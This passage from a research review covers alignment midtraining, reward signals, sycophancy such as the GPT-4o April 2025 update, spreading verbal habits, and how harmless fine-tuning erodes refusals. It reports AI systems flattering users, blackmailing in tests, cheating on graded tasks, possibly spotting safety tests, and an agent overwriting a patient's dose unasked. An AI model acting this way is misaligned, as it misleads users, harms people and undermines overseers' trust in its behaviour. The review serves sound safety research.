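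However, post-training removed more of the effect when the good-AI documents were added late. With the "AI assistant" prompt, which is closest to the one the base models received, the lead over the unfiltered model shrank from 36 points to 29 for documents throughout training, from 39 to 21 for midtraining only, and from 44 to 27 for the final billion tokens. The models kept about 80%, 50% and 60% of their original leads, though these figures are rough because they compare single runs. The model given the documents only in the final billion tokens still finished almost level with the one given them throughout, because it started from a rate of 1%.

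Training on documents about AI modestly reduced ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, with larger drops on some reasoning tests.

### More training, harmless and harmful

Tice and colleagues next trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed about where post-training had left them, with no sign of the return toward earlier behavior that elasticity predicts. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether the documents protected anything, because the rates held steady for every model, including the unfiltered one. This kind of training may not affect misalignment.

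The team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or reckless advice about extreme sports. Each of these can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. All four models showed it, and no choice of pretraining text consistently protected against it. After training on the financial advice, the model pretrained on documents about good AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

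### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. The researchers invented a job in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter or choose the cheapest crew. The charter sets rules about skill, workload and turn-taking, and never mentions price. The team midtrained models of 12 to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated text. Each model was then briefly trained to follow general instructions, and after that trained on 8,192 example assignments.

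In the basic version, every example fits both motives. In one example, five crews bid for a voyage of difficulty 4. Only one crew, Kest, has the required skill, and its bid, which works out to 405 coins, is also the lowest. The model learns how to do the job from these examples, but they don't show why Kest is the right answer. The test then uses assignments where the charter and the price point to different crews.

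The table shows how often the largest model followed the charter in those tests, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 164 examples favor profit | 164 examples favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The documents determined the outcome as long as the examples were ambiguous. But when the team replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones in which the cheapest crew won, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17%.

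The 2% figure makes the result look more lopsided than it is, because the other 98% of the final-stage examples contained no information about motive. The 164 charter examples also had a large effect on the control model. Even with these examples, the documents still had some influence on the profit model, which followed the charter half as often as the control did. Baines and colleagues describe the profit model's preference as reversed, but it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, slightly more often than it followed the charter. Most of this influence was absent in the smaller models.

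The 164 profit examples changed the charter model's decisions almost completely, but its conversation barely changed. With or without the examples, it could answer questions about the charter's rules and endorsed them about equally often. Anyone who checked its character by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

The team also tested whether documents can cover rules that later training leaves out. The charter has seven clauses that can decide between crews. In this test, every training example followed the charter, but only five of those clauses ever decided an assignment. On the other two, the charter documents raised the largest model's rate from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the team replaced documents that worked through examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented programming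 language called Python 4, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to use the others. These results give little support to the hope that a description of good character will cover every situation developers didn't think to demonstrate.

These experiments are limited because most cells in the results come from one training run, the task is simple, and the instruction training used about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training. Baines and colleagues also copied public methods, and they expect that leading companies have better ones.

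### Two companies, two answers on reinforcement learning

Baines and colleagues survey several studies from 2026 with conflicting findings on whether such effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report the clearest positive result. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The stories were mostly about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was about blackmail. With a large set of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The team then ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model, and the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged.

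OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test. A team trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy's documents described good AIs, and the other's described bad ones. A third copy did not get this training. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through example answers and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

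On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order but differed less than Tice and colleagues had found. On tests of realistic conversation, the good-AI and bad-AI copies behaved about equally well on most measures, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tasks where the model used tools or wrote code, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. One possible explanation from OpenAI is that any text about misalignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good behavior faster. Another is that a model that has read 230,000 documents about AI safety gets better at recognizing safety tests, which would raise its score without changing how it treats users.

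The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail, where Anthropic found its large improvement, was the only conversation test on which OpenAI's good-AI copy clearly beat the bad-AI copy, and the only one on which scores didn't improve during reinforcement learning. The documents may help in dramatic situations that resemble stories about AI but make little difference in ordinary work.

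In Baines and colleagues' experiments with a 26-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence, even though it rewarded only assignments on which both motives agreed. When the model answered without written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 points, and all versions of the model ended up mildly favoring the cheapest crew. When it wrote out its reasoning, it often went through the charter's criteria, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

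Other studies fit the same pattern. Anthropic found that midtraining on documents about a model's intended behavior, combined with fine-tuning on aligned answers, worked better than the fine-tuning alone at every size it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. According to Baines and colleagues, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that training on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the constitution.

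### Compassion for animals

Safety is a difficult trait to study in these experiments because nearly all post-training data supports it to some degree. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, which ordinary post-training barely addresses. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already an assistant and trained one copy on roughly 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals. They trained another copy on questions and compassionate answers about similar subjects. On a 26-question test graded by another model, the document copy scored 77% and the question-and-answer copy scored 40%. The comparison was uneven because the document copy had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

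Both copies then had ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the document copy scored 47.9% and the question-and-answer copy 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The question-and-answer copy improved during this training, so the scores must partly reflect general skill at answering questions, and the final tie doesn't prove that the documents no longer had any effect. But the document copy's drop from 77% to 48% shows that most of that effect was fragile.

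This looks very different from the durability that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents after the model had become an assistant. But in a separate experiment they started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still lowered its score a great deal, which casts doubt on this explanation. The amount of data may also matter, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used even in their late-stage runs. Post-training may matter too, because Tice and colleagues included more than 100,000 safety examples in theirs, while nothing in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's instruction data encouraged concern for animals.

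The separate experiment does support the original hypothesis in one respect. Documents stating that AI assistants care about animals raised the score more than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. Training text about AI in particular seems to carry over to a model's own behavior.

### A starting point more than an anchor

Current evidence suggests that text about AI gives a model's character a favorable starting point but does little to keep it from changing. The effects last when later training reinforces the same traits, as in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and sometimes when later training doesn't address them. A small amount of training toward opposing traits overrides the effects. The animal-welfare result suggests that unrelated training can also do this if few documents were used to instill the trait.

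Text used throughout pretraining might have a more lasting effect than this, since about 80% of its lead survived post-training. But it failed its only hard test so far, fine-tuning on bad advice. SafeLM's refusals did survive fine-tuning on school mathematics, but its training text showed refusals directly, while most of the documents here describe how an AI behaves. Nobody has compared the two kinds of text in the same model.

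Commercial models are already trained on these documents. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. If such a model's behavior changed suddenly between two versions, the cause could be a few hundred post-training examples, even if both versions were trained on the same documents. The new version might still describe its principles exactly as before.

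## Reward signals in post-training

A few hundred example answers can override a trait, but reinforcement learning can override one without any examples, using only the scores that reward signals give to the model's own answers. Developers choose these signals, but the resulting behavior is sometimes not what they intended. OpenAI has linked this stage of training to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and to its increasingly frequent mentions of goblins from late 2025 to spring 2026.

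### How several scores become one

Some scores come from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a reward model to predict which answers human raters would prefer. Raters compare answers in pairs, and training fits a reward $r$ to each answer so that

$$P(\text{raters prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

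If raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time, the flattering answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A chat assistant needs several scores at once. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like it. The company says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the behavior that comes out of training. Its account gives neither the weights nor the formula, but the simplest way to combine $k$ signals is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

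$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

In an invented example, a main reward scores accuracy and good judgment, and a second reward scores user approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the honest answer's total is $1 - 0.7w$ and the flattering answer's total is $0.6 + 0.3w$. The honest answer has the higher total when $w$ is below 0.4, and the flattering answer does when $w$ is above 0.4, even though the answers and scoring procedures are unchanged.

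How much the behavior changes depends on how hard training pushes. A common method maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured with the same KL divergence that appears in on-policy distillation. If training finds the best possible solution, the odds of a flattering answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{P_0(\text{flattering})}{P_0(\text{honest})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{\beta}\right)$$

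where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. With equal starting odds, the invented example gives these rates of flattery:

| Weight on approval | Flattery with β = 0.05 | Flattery with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 38% |
| 35% | 27% | 44% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 73% | 56% |
| 50% | 88% | 62% |

At the lower value of β, raising the weight on approval from 30% to 50% turns a mostly honest model into a mostly flattering one. Changes that look tolerable alone can also be harmful together. Suppose the weight on approval is 30% and a team plans three changes that each add 5 percentage points. Any one of them raises flattery from 12% to 27%, but all three raise it to 73%.

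The effect also depends on the starting odds. If earlier training left one flattering answer for every 99 honest ones, the move from 30% to 50% raises flattery only from 0.1% to 7%. The reward has little to amplify in a model that almost never flatters, so earlier layers can protect a trait for a while. But a second round with the same reward, starting from the new model, would bring the rate to 36%.

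### Why approval favors agreement

The formula describes how a difference in reward becomes a difference in behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) directly tested whether real rewards favor agreement. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is flattery or undue agreement. Their β is the inverse of the one above. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

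On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As the researchers drew more candidate answers from an ordinary model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimizing harder for the same reward can therefore make an assistant more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority. However, the model wrote the 128 scored answers under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may not resemble what it would write without those instructions.

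A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.2 and equal starting odds, that gap gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, so the trained model would choose the flattering answer 88% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. Raters who share the user's mistaken belief may think a correction is wrong, and even raters who don't share it may feel better about a supportive answer. The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users do when they give a thumbs-up in a chat product.

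### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI combined several separately developed changes in this update, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

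The company's checks before the release gave mixed results. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behavior felt slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discourages it, but no test in the release process measured it.

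OpenAI released an update with good test results despite a few expert testers' unfavorable impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on a fixed question set or the approval of ordinary users.

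OpenAI watched user feedback and early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

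The rollback is good evidence that the fault came with the update, but it doesn't show which changes in the update caused it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change "may have played a part", that it believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also says memory may have made the problem worse in some cases. To establish the cause, the company would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time, and its account includes no such experiment. The invented example above behaves much as OpenAI describes, but it shows only that the mechanism could have caused the change.

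The problem may have started before April 24. Engadget quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. If so, restoring the previous version reversed the latest increase in sycophancy but not all of the earlier one.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior or personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgment. It also planned an early-testing phase that users could opt into. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data. In its first statement, it said it was revising how it collected feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

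### Traits that nobody scored

A trait can also spread when no reward signal measures it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology, where it gives the change in an average trait from one generation to the next. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the trait's rate is then

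$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

the covariance of the two across all answers. Suppose 10% of answers contain some verbal habit, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.09 and of all others by 0.99. The rate rises to 10.9%, which is hardly noticeable. If every update shifts the odds by the same ratio, the rate reaches 43% after 20 updates.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right between training runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost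 no effect on the model's answers. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion helps a model that is bad at arithmetic only if the suggestion is right more often than that.

This result complicates the GPT-4o explanation because it shows a model can become sycophantic without any reward for approval. A developer could drop all user ratings and still get a model that agrees too readily, if agreeing usually led to the right answer in training. However, the experiment used a tiny model and one kind of question. A larger model that could do the sums would gain less from following the suggestion.

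### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" shows more clearly how rewards spread a habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked the team to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time.

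The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the team found where they were concentrated. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, had a system prompt instructing the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

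That ratio alone doesn't show that the rewards were responsible, since a prompt that asks for whimsy will produce some anyway. The team therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been about 50%.

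Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some subjects call for both goblins and high scores, but it can't show that the reward responded to the creatures themselves. Playful answers may have scored well because they were playful and just happened to mention goblins, as in Soubki and colleagues' account. This affects the repair, because a reward that favors playfulness in general could promote another verbal habit once the goblins are gone. The team searched further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

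OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared in answers written without that prompt. Over the course of training, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. The odds formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change for unrewarded prompts. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one can change its answers to others. Something else in training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI says only that its evidence as a whole suggests the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

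Training on the model's own answers then made the habit more permanent. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples in a later round of training. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes goblins more frequent, some of the answers with goblins become training examples, and the next model learns the habit from those examples even where no reward applies. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5.

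In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed at once. OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions telling the model to leave out goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless the user's request clearly called for them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the line. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove it. Removing it brings the goblins back, so the habit is still in the weights.

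### What a rollback can't reach

The flattery appeared within days of one release, and OpenAI could remove it by restoring the version it had used the week before. The goblin habit grew over several releases. Mentions nearly tripled with GPT-5.1, which was already a break by the standard of a lasting jump between versions. But the word was still rare because it had started from a very low rate, and it became a nuisance only after later releases added to the increase. By then, going back to a version without the habit would have meant giving up several generations of other improvements. Restoring old weights also doesn't change the training data, and OpenAI found the habit in the data for GPT-5.5.

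Post-training data may be hard to clean. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal update from a Google DeepMind team, studied three traits that Gemini models inherited through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training that uses example answers: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Another model, the teacher, had written the answers, and deleting those that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove it from the trained model.

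For date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. One explanation is that the replacement answers teach a different behavior, while after deletion the original teacher's remaining answers still teach the trait. They don't yet know which features of the teacher's answers carry it.

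The goblins should be easier to remove than a tendency to blackmail, because a word search finds nearly all of them and OpenAI also removed the reward. But if Engels and Nanda's result applies, a filter for creature words would miss whatever the same models' other answers pass on. Rewriting some of the examples with an unaffected model might work better. OpenAI could check by comparing GPT-5.5 with the next model trained on filtered data, though its April account came too early to include this test.

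### How far a habit spreads

Another developer, the AI company Reflection, has since described the same kind of leak, which it caught before releasing its first open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In some training tasks, a simulated customer left out necessary information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. Afterwards, it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations as well.

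Reflection's repair used multiplication instead of a weighted sum. The team added one grader that penalized unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and another that penalized holding back, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. It then multiplied the helpfulness reward by the two graders' results. With multiplication, a fault that halves the reward does so however charming the answer is, whereas in a weighted sum the charm can make up for the fault. Reflection set the size of each penalty according to how often the grader's flags agreed with human judgments. It says the unwanted questions became less common but doesn't give rates.

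The penalty suits a fault that developers already know about. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. In the invented example, with approval at 50% of the weight, that penalty is 0.1 off the flattering answer's reward. The researchers warn, however, that any automatic detector of agreement makes mistakes, and that a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit those mistakes.

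To teach Beam to admit ignorance, Reflection first used five levels of reward, from a confident correct answer down to a confident wrong one. The grader judged confidence by the wording, and the model learned to use wording that scored well. The team switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Before this training, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions that it declined with little reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. The tasks used for this training made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning mixture, so a small share of the rewards can change a trait considerably.

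The right weights for a reward's components can also change during training. Every two weeks, Reflection asked people to rate the newest version of the model on nine qualities. With early versions, their overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and staying on the subject mattered more. A reward fitted to the early ratings would have kept training the model toward longer answers after people stopped wanting them.

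OpenAI has also used this kind of spread deliberately. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that researchers added a small share of training tasks that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including in fields the tasks hadn't covered, and training on health conversations alone reduced deception elsewhere. But trained habits don't always spread this widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on badly designed tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the prompt made a situation look like another graded task.

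Developers can't yet tell in advance which of these patterns a new reward will produce. The Price equation accounts for a change by comparing the model before and after an update, but Soubki and colleagues say it does not forecast the rest of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Both methods require someone to choose which trait to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and it counted mentions of goblins in November only because one researcher happened to notice them.

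## What later fine-tuning does to post-trained safety

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after its safety training has finished. A school software company might fine-tune a chat model on its own lessons, and a developer might train a model further on mathematics before the next release. Neither intends to change how the model handles harmful requests. Yet in some experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data makes the model comply with many harmful requests it used to refuse, while in others the model keeps most of its safe behavior.

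There is a simple reason to expect some loss. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights $W$ to make the answers in the new dataset more probable, which means minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q_i, W)$$

where $q_i$ is a prompt in the dataset and $a_i$ is its answer. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, nothing in this sum penalizes a change that weakens refusals. Shang and colleagues add that safety post-training uses relatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, so later updates can easily overwrite its effects.

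### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the loss of safety in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both models for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Before and after this training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table counts only answers that scored 5.

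| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. With 330 requests, a rate of 16% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so all of these increases are too large to be due to chance.

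Larger updates and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra passes through the data didn't always add to it. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others, in both models and with every dataset. Mixing 250 examples of safe behavior into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 examples gave 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

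### Refusals a few words deep

The 2023 paper suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more specific explanation, that safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

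The researchers then compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models gave to each token of a harmful answer. The models differed most on the first few tokens and much less on later ones. This follows from how developers train for safety. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. And if a model always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning, the reward hardly ever penalizes what would come after a harmful opening.

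The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request, and a 90% chance of finishing the answer once it has started. It then complies with 63% of harmful requests. If safety training cuts the first chance to 1% and leaves the second at 90%, compliance falls to 0.9%. If the developer then trains the model on harmless everyday instructions, where every answer starts by doing what the user asked, the first chance might rise to 20%, which would bring harmful compliance back up to 18%. These figures are invented, but the increase is about the size of the ones measured in 2023.

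To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure to protect the opening. They multiplied the update for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_t / p_t^0)^{\beta_t}}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability and $p_t^0$ is its probability under the original safe model. The two are equal at the start, so the weight is 1. For tokens two to five, $\beta_t$ was 2, so if training tripled a token's probability, the weight fell to 0.2 and further updates slowed down. From the sixth token on, $\beta_t$ was 0.1, and the same change left the weight at about 0.95.

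| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary training | Llama-2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Protecting the opening prevented most of the safety loss in Llama-2, which is good evidence that the damage came mainly from changes to the first few words. The model learned summarizing and database queries almost as well as with ordinary training, but its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma, a Google model of similar size, hardly lost any safety even with ordinary training. As with SafeLM and its ordinary counterpart, refusal rates before fine-tuning did not predict which model would lose less safety.

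### Deeper training and newer models

Researchers have tried to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and the resulting model lost less safety in harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents examples in planned stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models.

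Safety training seems to be shallower in what models write than in what they can detect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can recognize a harmful answer from a model's internal activity, even far into the text. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it strengthens as the answer goes on. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal of harm and still continue writing the harmful text.

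Newer models don't clearly retain their safety training better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Llama-2's rate of harmful compliance by about two percentage points, compared with 12 to 18 points for the SmolLM2 and newer Llama models with ordinary safety post-training that Shang and colleagues studied. The test requests and training settings differed, so these results can't establish whether newer models are better or worse, but they do show that the same kind of harmless data can have very different effects. Plaut cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that training on written-out reasoning can worsen the loss of safety.

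### Safety that lasted in agents

Contrary to his expectation, Plaut found a different pattern in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools, and a third gives separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be. An agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote the medical record. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose.

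Plaut had planned to train safe models for helpfulness and see what they lost, but none of the 19 open-weight models he tried was safe enough to start with. They usually acted at the first opportunity. So he trained four of them for safety, then for helpfulness. He also tried the reverse order, each kind of training alone, and both together.

For training data, he ran 27 models on every task, recorded 3,888 attempts, and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better attempt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, with β again limiting how far the model moves. He trained each model on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. One language model scored the training data and another scored the test, so a model couldn't succeed by learning one scorer's quirks.

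The table shows the share of each gain that survived the opposite kind of training. A lower β allows more change.

| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
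| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Helpfulness training left safety mostly intact, but safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness. The value above 1 for Qwen is probably noise, since its 95% confidence interval (0.81 to 1.38) includes 1.

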